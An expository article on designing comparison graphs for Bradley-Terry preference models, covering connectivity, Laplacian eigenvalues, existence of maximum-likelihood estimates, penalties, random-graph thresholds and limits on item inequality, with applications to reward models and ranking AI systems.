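# Comparison-graph design: choosing which pairs to compare when learning preferences

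## What is a comparison graph, and what is learned from it?

A preference model gives each item in a set a numerical score, learned from judgements such as "this one is better than that one". The items can be chess players, paintings, answers from a chatbot or whole AI models. In the comparison graph, each item is a point, and an edge joins two items if a judge has compared them. Designing the graph means choosing the edges and deciding how many judgements to collect for each. The choice matters because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of items. Ten items make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950, and 1,000 make 499,500.

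One use of such scores in AI is training reward models, which are models that score an AI system's answers. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, the reward model learns from their picks, and developers then train the AI system to produce answers that score highly. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Another use is ranking AI models. The items are then the models themselves, and each comparison records a preference between two models' answers to one prompt, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*.

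The third use is to elicit an AI system's own judgements. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had a vision-language model compare all 1,225 pairs among 50 images of paintings, and then compare each further image with ten of those 50. They turned the choices into scores and trained the same model on those scores. The rank correlation between the model's scores and human experts' scores rose from 0.504 to 0.709.

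### Why compare instead of grade?

Asking people to compare two things directly can be more accurate than working out the comparison from separate grades, even though a mark out of 100 carries more information than a single "better" or "worse". *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this in seven experiments on a crowdsourcing site, each with 100 people. Some participants estimated a number, such as the distance between two cities, and others saw the same questions in pairs and picked the larger answer. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons. For city distances, the converted numbers gave the wrong order 46% of the time, against 17% for direct comparisons. For the areas of circles, the figures were 18% and 6%. The gap was smaller in the other tasks, but direct comparison was more accurate and faster in all seven. People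 evidently do not compare two things by first grading each. Comparison also removes a calibration problem, since one person's 7 may be another person's 5.

The experiments do not establish how many comparisons are needed to replace one grade. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that, apart from constant factors, the best achievable error depends on the numbers of items and judgements in the same way whether people compare items or grade them. The choice between comparing and grading therefore depends on how noisy a single judgement of each kind is, which a small pilot can measure.

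Experts, like crowds, agree more when they compare items than when they rate them. In the painting study, Zhao and colleagues asked 15 specialists to judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways. Agreement among them, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The ratings were still useful because comparisons can put paintings in order but cannot show whether the whole collection is good or bad. The researchers therefore fixed the scale using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on.

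The evidence for AI judges is more divided. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade the answers in 7,000 pairs on a scale from 0 to 100. The two grades were identical in 59.8% of the pairs, but when GPT-5 compared the answers directly, it declared a tie in only 3.9%. Counting a tie as half right, direct comparison raised its agreement with the reference labels from 60.5% to 80.6%. However, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, inserted features that appeal to an AI judge without improving the answer, and these flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. Direct comparison lets an AI judge make finer distinctions, but it can also make the judge easier to mislead, which is a concern for developers who train against its verdicts.

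### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from comparisons to scores one needs an assumption about how scores produce outcomes. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item i a positive strength w_i, and the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j).

The score is the logarithm of the strength, theta_i = log w_i. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by w_i gives the same model in terms of scores:

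P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(theta_i − theta_j))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of theta_i − theta_j, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the difference grows.

If four answers to a prompt, A, B, C and D, have strengths 4, 2, 1 and 1, their scores are 1.386, 0.693, 0 and 0. These scores determine the win probability for each of the six pairs.

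| Pair | Calculation | Probability that the first answer wins | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 / (4 + 2) | 0.667 | 0.693 |
| A and C | 4 / (4 + 1) | 0.800 | 1.386 |
| A and D | 4 / (4 + 1) | 0.800 | 1.386 |
| B and C | 2 / (2 + 1) | 0.667 | 0.693 |
| B and D | 2 / (2 + 1) | 0.667 | 0.693 |
| C and D | 1 / (1 + 1) | 0.500 | 0 |

If the strengths were 40, 20, 10 and 10, every probability in the table would stay the same. Multiplying all strengths by the same positive number adds the same constant to every score, and no number of comparisons can determine that constant. Researchers usually fix it by requiring the scores to sum to zero.

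The table also shows why some pairs can be left out. The odds of A against B are 2 to 1, the odds of B against C are 2 to 1, and the odds of A against C are 4 to 1, which is the product of the first two. Someone who knew the first two could calculate the third without comparing A with C. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this property to the statistician I. J. Good, who showed in 1955 that requiring it leads to the Bradley-Terry model.

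The main alternative is the Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic curve with a cumulative Gaussian curve. The psychologist Louis Thurstone reasoned that a judge's impression of an item fluctuates between occasions, and that the judge prefers whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. In Case V, the simplest version in his *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, impressions of all items fluctuate equally. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models seldom differ by much in practice. If the four answers have Thurstone scores such that A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.667 each, A beats C with probability 0.806, compared with 0.800 under Bradley-Terry.

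Thurstone published his law in 1927. Zermelo derived the other model in 1929 to rate chess players (*Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*), and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

### Graphs and sampling distributions

The sampling distribution Q describes how often judges compare each pair, which a list of edges leaves out. It gives each pair of items i and j a probability Q_ij, and these probabilities sum to 1, so about m × Q_ij of m comparisons are between i and j. A pair with Q_ij = 0 has no edge. Fotakis, Kalavasis and Tzamos (2022), in *Perfect Sampling from Pairwise Comparisons*, treat Q_ij as the weight of the edge, and most of the theory uses this weighted graph.

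Four shapes come up again and again. With ten items they look like this:

- In the complete graph every item has an edge to every other, 45 edges in all, as in a round-robin tournament.
- In the star one item sits at the centre and the other nine each have a single edge, to the centre. A laboratory that tests every new model against one fixed baseline builds a star.
- In the path the items stand in a line and each has edges only to its neighbours. It too has nine edges, but a chain of nine comparisons separates the two ends.
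- In two clusters joined by one edge, which graph theorists call a barbell, the items form two groups of five. Each group is complete within itself, and a single edge crosses between them, for 21 edges in total.

As the barbell graph grows, the edge between its two groups becomes a smaller share of the total. With 100 items in two groups of 50, the graph has 2,451 edges, so if judges spread their comparisons evenly over the edges, only one comparison in 2,451 helps place one group relative to the other. Without that edge, no comparison would, which is why the graph has to be connected.

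Real designs usually fall between these shapes. Zhao and colleagues had experts judge 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category of painting, enough that any two paintings were either compared with each other or both compared with a third. In a proxy study of the effect of leaving out half the pairs, the ranking from 612 pairs correlated at 0.986 with the ranking from all 1,225.

### From outcomes to scores

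Suppose judges compare i and j m_ij times and i wins y_ij of these comparisons. Write p_ij for the probability that i beats j under some candidate set of scores. If the outcomes are independent of one another, the probability of the particular sequence of wins and losses that the judges produced is the product, over all compared pairs, of

p_ij^(y_ij) × (1 − p_ij)^(m_ij − y_ij).

Viewed as a function of the scores, this product is the likelihood. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of scores that makes it as large as possible. Computers work with its logarithm, which Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, write as a sum over pairs:

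log-likelihood = sum of [ y_ij log p_ij + (m_ij − y_ij) log(1 − p_ij) ].

Setting the derivative with respect to each score to zero shows that, under the fitted scores, each item's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won.

The four answers can be arranged in a path, A to B to C to D, with 30 comparisons on each edge. If A beats B 20 times, B beats C 20 times and C beats D 15 times, the estimated strengths are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 : 1, which matches the true strengths. If chance gives A two extra wins over B, the odds on that edge become 22 to 8, or 2.75, and the estimated strength of A relative to C rises from 4 to 5.5, although nobody has compared A with C. No other route connects A to the other answers, so no other comparisons can correct the error.

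A graph with a loop can show whether a single set of scores fits the results. Suppose judges compare A, B and C in all three pairings, 30 times each, and A beats B, B beats C and A beats C 20 times each. Odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C imply odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, or 24 wins out of 30. A won only 20, so no scores can match all three results. The maximum-likelihood estimate is a compromise, with a probability of 0.615 for A over B and for B over C, and 0.718 for A over C. A's expected wins are then about 18.4 against B and 21.6 against C, which add up to the 40 it won. With so few comparisons, the mismatch could easily be luck, but the same proportions in far more data would suggest preferences that do not fit a single set of scores.

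### Three ways of choosing pairs

A designer can fix the pairs in advance, as in the familiar round-robin. Shah and colleagues (2015) study this setting, fixing both the pairs and the number of repetitions before the first judgement.

The designer can instead choose pairs at random, and theorists do this in two ways. Fotakis and colleagues draw a pair from Q for every comparison, so the same pair may come up many times. Han and colleagues analyse a scheme that decides once, at random, whether to include each pair in the graph, with probability p_ij for the pair i and j. Judges then compare every included pair at least once. When this probability is the same for all pairs, the result is an Erdős–Rényi graph, the standard model of a random network.

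Under adaptive choice, the designer looks at the outcomes so far before picking the next pair. A knockout tournament works this way, because the first-round results decide who meets in the second. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) studies this kind of choice. Adaptive choice makes the statistics harder. Fang and colleagues observe that the usual analysis assumes that the choice of pairs does not depend on how strong the items are, and that a designer who steers comparisons towards the apparent leaders breaks this assumption.

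### Learning cost and the meaning of error

The sample complexity of a design is the number of comparisons m it needs to reduce the error to a given level. In the standard results, m grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. For a given permitted error, m depends on the graph and on how error is measured.

One way to measure the error in the estimated scores is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between estimated and true scores. Another is the largest error on any single item. If 99 of 100 scores are almost exact and the other is off by 1, the root-mean-square error is about 0.1 and the largest error is 1. A reward model with these errors would score most answers accurately but badly misjudge one, which matters if training pushes the AI system towards that answer.

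Sometimes only the order matters. A small enough worst-item error guarantees the correct order, because two items cannot change places if each score is off by less than half the gap between them. In the four-answer example, the gap between A and B, and between B and C, is 0.693, so errors below 0.346 keep A first and B second. C and D have equal scores, so they have no correct order. Smaller gaps require smaller errors, so near-ties take many comparisons to order. If two scores differ by 0.01, the better item wins 50.25% of the time, and it takes about 40,000 direct comparisons to reduce the standard error of the estimated gap to 0.01.

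## When can the scores be recovered at all?

Extra judgements reduce the error only if the compared pairs link all the items. Otherwise, some score differences stay unknown however many judgements are collected. Even when the graph is connected, the outcomes can be so one-sided that the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. Repeating the same comparisons usually fixes one-sided outcomes, but a disconnected graph needs comparisons between new pairs.

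### Why the graph has to be connected

Suppose judges compare every pair in the graph so many times that the share of wins equals the true win probability. No real data set from the same graph is more informative, so a score difference that can't be recovered in this case can't be recovered in practice either.

Each compared pair fixes one score difference. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for that difference gives

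theta_i − theta_j = log( p_ij / (1 − p_ij) ),

where p_ij is the probability that i beats j.

Odds multiply along a path, as in the four-answer example, so score differences, which are the logarithms of the odds, add. A connected graph has a path between any two items, and the win probabilities along that path determine the difference between their scores. Requiring the scores to sum to zero then determines the scores themselves.

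In a disconnected graph, some group of items has no edge to the rest. Adding a constant c to every score in that group changes only the score differences between items inside the group and items outside it, and judges never compare those pairs. Every observable probability is therefore the same for every value of c, so the comparison outcomes cannot be used to estimate c.

Suppose the four answers A, B, C and D have strengths 4, 2, 1 and 1, and judges compare only A with B and C with D. A beats B with probability 2/3, and C beats D with probability 1/2. These probabilities would be the same if C and D both had strength 100, which would make them the best answers, or 0.01, which would make them the worst.

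Fotakis and colleagues require the support of the sampling distribution Q, meaning the pairs with Q_ij above zero, to contain a spanning tree, which is a set of n − 1 edges that joins all n items without forming a loop. The star and the path are spanning trees, and the complete graph and the barbell each contain many. For 1,000 items, 999 well-chosen pairs out of 499,500 are enough to make the scores identifiable. Fotakis and colleagues also limit how unequal two compared items may be, but this affects how efficiently the scores can be learned, not whether the probabilities determine them. The proof also assumes that all judges share one set of scores. If raters with different scores are mixed together, the scores can be unrecoverable even from a complete graph.

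Some graphs are disconnected because items in different categories can't sensibly be compared. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of cars and phones. A customer can say which of two cars is better, or which of two phones, but a choice between a car and a phone makes little sense. The graph therefore consists of two complete graphs with no edges between them.

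In their model each customer has a separate set of scores, and customers with similar tastes in cars tend to have similar tastes in phones. Data on cars can therefore improve the estimated scores of phones relative to one another. The data still cannot show how phones compare with cars, so the researchers make each customer's scores sum to zero within each category. A phone with a score of 1.2 is then better than the average phone, and a car with a score of 0.8 is better than the average car, but the data don't show that the phone is better than the car. A seller who only needs to recommend a phone to someone looking for phones doesn't need that comparison. Reward-model training has a similar structure when people compare only answers to the same prompt.

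### The Laplacian and algebraic connectivity

A simple search along the edges will show whether a graph is connected. Theorists nevertheless prefer a test based on the Laplacian, because it also gives a number for how close the graph is to falling apart. The Laplacian L is a table with one row and one column per item. The entry for two different items i and j is −Q_ij, and the diagonal entry for item i is the sum of Q_ij over all its partners. For the path A, B, C, D with a third of the comparisons on each edge, it looks like this:

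| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 |

For any list v of n numbers, multiplying out the matrix product gives

v'Lv = sum over pairs of Q_ij (v_i − v_j)².

If v is a proposed change to the scores, then v'Lv is the average squared change in the score difference over the comparisons that judges make, since the Q_ij sum to 1. If this average is zero, the change doesn't affect any outcome that anyone will observe.

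An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which Lv = λv for some list v that is not all zeros. No eigenvalue is negative, because v'Lv is a sum of squares with non-negative weights. The smallest is always 0, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the differences between them. The second-smallest, called the algebraic connectivity or Fiedler value, is the smallest value that v'Lv can take when the entries of v sum to zero and their squares sum to 1.

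This shows why the algebraic connectivity is positive exactly when the graph is connected. If v'Lv is zero, v must take the same value at both ends of every edge. In a connected graph, v must then be constant, and because its entries sum to zero, they are all zero, which the condition on the squares rules out. So the algebraic connectivity of a connected graph is positive. In a disconnected graph, v can take one positive value on every item in one group and one negative value on every item outside it, chosen so that the total is zero. No edge joins items with different values, so v'Lv is zero, and so is the algebraic connectivity.

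Five ways of dividing comparisons among the four answers show how the eigenvalues behave.

| Design | Share of comparisons | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D only | 1/2 each | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Path with a weak middle edge | 0.495 on A–B, 0.01 on B–C, 0.495 on C–D | 0, 0.0099, 0.990, 1.000 |
| Path | 1/3 each | 0, 0.195, 0.667, 1.138 |
| Star | 1/3 each | 0, 0.333, 0.333, 1.333 |
| Complete graph | 1/6 each | 0, 0.667, 0.667, 0.667 |

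When only A–B and C–D are compared, the list (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which raises A and B together while lowering C and D, gives v'Lv = 0. L has one zero eigenvalue for each group, as Negahban and colleagues note for their categories, so here it has two. Moving one comparison in a hundred to the pair B and C makes all the scores identifiable, but raises the second eigenvalue only to 0.0099. How hard the scores are to learn depends heavily on how far this eigenvalue is above zero.

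### Why a connected graph can still give infinite scores

Real data consist of wins and losses, not exact probabilities, and a connected graph does not guarantee that the maximum-likelihood estimate is finite. Each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that a finite and unique estimate exists if and only if one can get from any item to any other by following the arrows, a property called strong connectedness. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, express the same condition as a requirement that no split of the items into two groups leaves one group winning every comparison between them.

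Such a split leaves no finite best estimate, because adding a positive constant to every score in the winning group always makes the observed outcomes between the groups more probable and leaves probabilities within each group unchanged. Without such a split, maximising the likelihood cannot push the scores apart without limit. Widely spread scores leave a wide gap somewhere in the order, and at least one item below the gap must have beaten an item above it. As the gap widens, the probability of that upset falls towards zero, and so does the likelihood.

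An unbeaten item is the most common case. If A beats B in all 30 of their comparisons, the likelihood is p^30, where p is the probability that A wins. This likelihood is 0.04 at p = 0.9 (a score difference of 2.2), 0.74 at p = 0.99 (a difference of 4.6) and 0.97 at p = 0.999 (a difference of 6.9). It keeps rising as the difference grows, so no finite difference maximizes it. An item that loses every comparison has the same problem in the other direction.

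A spanning tree with one comparison per edge never meets Ford's condition. Removing any edge splits the items into two groups, and that edge carried the only comparison between them, so one group won every comparison against the other. The scores are identifiable under this design, but no set of outcomes gives a finite estimate. Joining the ends of a path to form a ring helps only a little. With four items and one comparison per edge, only two of the 16 possible sets of outcomes meet the condition, those in which each item beats the next all the way around the ring. The estimate then gives all four items the same score.

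Repeating comparisons works better. On a path, each edge needs at least one win in each direction. For the four answers with strengths 4, 2, 1 and 1, the chance that every edge meets this condition is 10% with two comparisons per edge, 70% with five and 96% with ten. With 30 per edge, as in the earlier example, failure is very unlikely. Han and colleagues note that, for a fixed set of items, the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches the true scores if the graph is connected and the number of comparisons on every edge keeps growing.

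Designers can check Ford's condition only after the outcomes are in, but Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, show how to bound the risk of failure beforehand. They multiply the weight of each edge by p_ij(1 − p_ij), the Fisher information of one comparison, and take the Laplacian of the reweighted graph. If its second-smallest eigenvalue is at least 2 ln(n)/m, the probability that Ford's condition fails is at most 2/√n. A single round robin among 100 items meets this requirement if the strongest item is at most about 8.7 times as strong as the weakest. The bound is loose. For 100 items it is 20%, whereas the true risk when they are equally strong is far below one in a billion. However, it covers any connected graph and allows for very unequal items.

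When the condition fails, some of the results may still be usable. Butler and Whelan sort pairs of items by the chains of wins between them. If one chain runs from i to j and another runs back, the estimated win probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If chains run in only one direction, the estimate is 0 or 1. If no chain runs either way, the estimate is arbitrary, because every probability from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well.

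Estimates can be arbitrary even when the graph is connected. Suppose a laboratory compares two new models with a fixed baseline, and one wins 30 comparisons out of 30 while the other wins five out of five. Maximum likelihood then gives both models infinite scores and no basis for ranking one above the other. Fitting software may hide this. Butler and Whelan observe that an iterative program usually reaches its step limit because some estimates do not exist. The large scores it prints depend partly on when it stopped, so they recommend checking for missing chains before fitting.

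### What a penalty or a prior adds

Statisticians often avoid infinite estimates by adding a penalty for large scores. The ridge penalty is the most familiar. Instead of the log-likelihood alone, the program maximises

log-likelihood − (λ/2) × sum of theta_i²,

where λ is now a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. This always has a finite and unique solution. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) describes an equivalent Bayesian reading: the solution is the most probable set of scores if, before seeing any data, one treats each score as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ.

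Adding invented results can have much the same effect. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, describes two ways to do this. One adds a fraction of a win and a fraction of a loss between every pair of competitors. The other adds a phantom player of fixed strength and gives every real competitor a fractional win and a fractional loss against it. Both create chains of wins between all competitors in both directions, so Ford's condition holds. On data from the 2025 Major League Baseball season, both closely reproduced the ridge estimates after Glickman tuned them.

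*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) likewise alters the table of wins and losses so that the condition always holds and a unique estimate exists. If the graph is connected but the outcomes are one-sided, adding a fractional win in each direction for every pair already compared is enough. A disconnected graph needs invented results between its groups.

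The effect of the added information depends on which problem it solves. For item A, which won all 30 comparisons, ridge penalties with λ = 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give score differences of 2.96, 4.82 and 6.78. The penalty determines the exact size of the gap, but the data clearly show that A is better by a large margin. Further comparisons would reduce the penalty's influence.

The penalty alone determines the offset between the scores of unconnected groups. Shifting a whole group by a constant leaves the likelihood unchanged, so ridge regression uses the shift that minimizes the sum of squared scores. This gives every unconnected group an average score of zero, for any positive λ and any amount of data. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) presents the quadratic penalty as an alternative to imposing one condition per connected group, and notes the drawback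 that it shrinks estimates towards zero.

Suppose judges compare only two pairs of the four answers. A beats B in 20 of 30 comparisons, and C beats D in 15 of 30. A light ridge penalty gives A a score of about 0.35, B about −0.35, and C and D exactly 0. These scores imply that C beats B with probability 0.59. But B is actually twice as strong as C, so the true probability is 0.33. No number of additional comparisons on the same two pairs would correct this error.

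Tuning λ does not solve the problem. Cross-validation, for example, chooses λ by testing how well the fitted scores predict held-out comparisons, and none of those comparisons crosses between the groups. A full Bayesian analysis shows more of the uncertainty, since it reports a distribution for the offset between the groups as well as a single best value. With independent normal priors, the data do not change that distribution.

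The prior can also tightly constrain the offset between two groups' average scores. With λ = 1, this offset has a standard deviation of 1 if each group has two items, but only 0.2 if each has 50. Assuming independent scores therefore means assuming that large groups have nearly equal averages. This is reasonable if the items were divided at random, but not if one group contains last year's AI models and the other contains this year's.

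Someone who needs a single ranking should collect comparisons between the groups. Joining k groups takes at least k − 1 new pairs, each compared enough times to give a usable estimate. Without these comparisons, it is safer to publish a separate ranking for each group.

### How many random pairs connect the graph?

A designer who chooses every pair deliberately can connect 100 items with 99 pairs. Random selection takes more, because some draws join items that already have a path between them while other items wait for their first comparison. Erdős and Rényi (1959), in *On random graphs I*, worked out how many more. After (n/2) ln n + cn different random pairs, the probability that the graph is connected approaches

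exp( −exp(−2c) )

as n grows. The leading term, (n/2) ln n, is about 230 for 100 items and 3,450 for 1,000.

The formula comes from estimating how many items have not yet been compared. A random pair leaves out a given item with probability 1 − 2/n, so after m draws the expected number of items not yet compared is about n × exp(−2m/n), which falls to 1 when m reaches (n/2) ln n. Erdős and Rényi proved that for large n, around this point, the graph almost certainly consists of one large connected part and perhaps a few isolated items. Once every item has been compared, the graph is therefore very likely to be connected.

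Their theorem assumes that no pair comes up twice, but independent draws from a uniform Q can repeat. The difference is small. In 230 draws from the 4,950 pairs among 100 items, only about five repeat an earlier pair.

When pairs are drawn at random, most items become connected early. Erdős and Rényi's *On the evolution of random graphs* describes how a giant connected part emerges once the number of edges passes n/2, where n is the number of items. By the time there are n edges, it contains about 80% of the items. For 100 items, one could therefore draw 100 random pairs, then link each part that is still separate to the giant part. This uses fewer pairs than drawing at random until the last item comes up.

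The threshold of (n/2) ln n pairs is a minimum, and planning for exactly that many is risky because c is then zero and the chance of a connected graph is only about 37%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 380 pairs for 100 items and 4,940 for 1,000.

A finite estimate needs more draws than connectivity does. After 230 random draws among 100 items, four or five items will typically have had exactly one comparison. Each has therefore won or lost all its comparisons, so Ford's condition fails. If all items are equally strong, a given item wins each draw with probability 1/n, and the expected number of items without a win falls to 1 only after about n ln n draws, twice the connectivity threshold. A 95% chance that every item has both a win and a loss requires about 830 draws for 100 items and 10,600 for 1,000. Unequal strengths raise these numbers, because weak items seldom win.

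Finite scores can still be inaccurate. Fang and colleagues survey results showing that, if every pair has the same chance of entering the graph, the largest error on any item goes to zero as n grows, provided the number of pairs is a large enough constant multiple of the connectivity threshold. When some pairs are more likely than others, Han and colleagues prove the same for items of limited dynamic range if the least likely pair enters the graph with a probability that grows faster than (ln n)²/n. The threshold corresponds to a probability of (ln n)/n. For 1,000 items, (ln n)²/n is about 4.8%, which would mean about 24,000 pairs, seven times the 3,450 at the threshold. These theorems describe how the number of pairs must grow with n, but they don't give the number needed for a particular set of 100 or 1,000 items.

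## How unequal may two compared items be?

Even in a connected graph, comparing two very unequal items gives little information about the size of the gap between them, because the stronger item wins nearly every time. Theorists therefore limit how unequal the items may be. Some limit the gap within each compared pair and others limit it across the whole set of items, and this choice can change the number of comparisons a guarantee requires by many orders of magnitude.

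### The limit on each compared pair

Fotakis and colleagues call a problem "efficiently learnable" if there is a constant phi, greater than 1, such that every compared pair satisfies

1/phi ≤ w_i / w_j ≤ phi.

With phi = 2, judges may compare items of strength 4 and 2, but not items of strength 4 and 1. Pairs that nobody compares can be unequal by any amount.

The condition guarantees a minimum amount of information from each comparison. Write r for the strength of the stronger item divided by that of the weaker. The stronger item wins with probability p = r/(1 + r), so the Fisher information is

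p(1 − p) = r / (1 + r)².

This is 0.25 when r = 1 and falls steadily as r grows. Among the pairs that the condition allows, it is therefore smallest when r = phi:

p(1 − p) ≥ phi / (1 + phi)².

Fotakis and colleagues print a looser bound, which for phi = 2 gives 0.056 instead of 0.222.

To see why this quantity matters, suppose judges compare a pair k times. The observed share of wins has variance p(1 − p)/k. The estimated score difference is the logarithm of the observed odds, and a small error in the share of wins becomes an error 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the log odds. Multiplying the variance by the square of that factor gives

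variance of the estimated score difference ≈ 1 / (k p(1 − p)).

Halving the information therefore doubles the number of comparisons needed.

| Strength ratio | Probability that the stronger item wins | Fisher information | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 | Chance that ten comparisons show no upset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 400 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 450 | 0.017 |
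| 10 | 0.909 | 0.083 | 1,210 | 0.386 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0098 | 10,201 | 0.905 |

(Equal items cannot produce an upset, so the first row gives the chance that one particular item wins all ten.)

Moderate inequality requires few extra comparisons. A ratio of 2 requires only an eighth more than an even match, and a ratio of 10 requires about three times as many as an even match. For larger ratios, the number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to the ratio. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) uses a simpler lower bound on the information, 1/(4 phi), which shows the same pattern.

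The last column shows why large ratios are hard to estimate. At a ratio of 100, the stronger item usually wins all ten comparisons. At a ratio of 1,000 it does so 99% of the time, so ten straight wins are almost no help in telling the two ratios apart. Some methods cannot use a pair in which one item won every comparison. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) gives an algorithm whose guarantee tolerates skewed strengths better than earlier ones did, provided that judges compare each pair many times. Chen explains that the algorithm needs many comparisons because its least-squares approach uses the observed log odds of every compared pair, which are infinite if one item always won.

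Lopsided pairs reliably show which item is better but give little information about the size of the gap. A single comparison gives the correct order 99% of the time at a ratio of 100, against 67% at a ratio of 2, so a large ratio helps when only the order of the two items matters. The condition matters when the size of the gap is also of interest, as in reward-model training, or when the pair is a link in a chain that connects other items.

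### Limiting the whole dynamic range

Shah and colleagues instead require the scores to sum to zero and each score to lie between −B and B, so the dynamic range is at most exp(2B). In a round robin, this is much the same as limiting the score gap within each compared pair, because judges compare the strongest item with the weakest. In a sparser graph, the two conditions can differ greatly.

In a path of 20 items where each item is twice as strong as the next, every compared pair has a ratio of 2, so the path meets the edge-by-edge condition with phi = 2. But the first item is 2^19, or 524,288, times as strong as the last, so B must be at least 6.6.

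A guarantee that depends on B is useless for the path. Shah and colleagues' bound on the total squared error contains a factor of exp(8B), as Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo note in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2022). For the path, this factor is about 7.6 × 10^22. The corresponding factor in Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo's bound is the square of the largest strength ratio among compared pairs, which is 4. Both bounds also contain factors that depend on the shape of the graph, but these are far too small to offset this difference.

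The same thing happens with the risk of infinite estimates. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) bounds the chance that, in at least one compared pair, one item wins every time. The proof adds up the chance for each pair, then simplifies the sum by replacing every pair's ratio with the full dynamic range. On the 20-item path, it takes about 5.5 million comparisons per pair to bring the simplified bound below 1%. With the actual ratio of 2 in the unsimplified sum, 19 comparisons per pair are enough.

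### Does a wide dynamic range have to be costly?

Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of any method grows without limit if B can be arbitrarily large. This can happen with only two items. If one is a million times as strong as the other, a data set of ordinary size will almost never contain an upset, so we cannot distinguish a ratio of a million from a ratio of a billion. The problem is that a large B allows compared pairs to be this unequal, which does not mean that a wide dynamic range is harmful in itself.

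Chen separates the two effects by fixing a limit on the ratio of each compared pair while allowing any finite dynamic range. Given enough comparisons, the maximum-likelihood estimate of any score difference then comes close to the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest possible variance of an unbiased estimate. Whatever the dynamic range, the error is at most the square root of this bound multiplied by a logarithmic factor and by the square root of the largest compared ratio, plus terms that vanish faster as comparisons accumulate.

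Most recent guarantees nevertheless include it:

- Han and colleagues assume that the dynamic range stays below a constant as the number of items grows. Their error bound has two terms, one proportional to the square root of the dynamic range and one proportional to the dynamic range itself. They mention that the range could be allowed to grow slowly, but do not work this out.
- Lee, Makur and Singh (2026), in *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries*, also assume a constant limit on the dynamic range.
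- Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, let the dynamic range vary, but their guarantee applies only if the algebraic connectivity, with each edge weighted by its number of comparisons, exceeds a constant times ln n times the square of the dynamic range. The bound on the largest error is then proportional to the dynamic range.

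For the 20-item path, Yang and Ma's requirement comes to about 33 trillion comparisons per pair, even if the unspecified constant is 1. But a few hundred comparisons per pair give good estimates.

These are upper bounds, so they do not show that the error must grow with the dynamic range. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound, but it shrinks as the range of permitted scores widens. The true worst-case error cannot shrink this way, because the wider range includes the narrower one, so the decline must come from the method of proof. On well-connected graphs, their upper and lower bounds differ by a logarithmic factor and the cube of the dynamic range. That cube is 1,000 when the strongest item is ten times as strong as the weakest.

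Comparing unequal items is a problem wherever a lopsided pair is the only link between two parts of the graph. A wide dynamic range stops being a problem once there are enough comparisons, but it is still unclear whether it matters when comparisons are scarce.

Even the edge-by-edge limit can be stricter than necessary. Li and colleagues point out that their bound depends on the single worst pair, so it is loose when most compared pairs are fairly equal and only a few are not. Adding a lopsided pair to an already well-connected graph contributes little information, but it doesn't reduce the information from the other comparisons.

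### Going through an intermediate item

If two items are very unequal, the designer can compare each with an item of intermediate strength instead of comparing them directly. Each comparison is then more informative, but the designer has to divide the comparisons between two pairs, and the errors on the two pairs add up.

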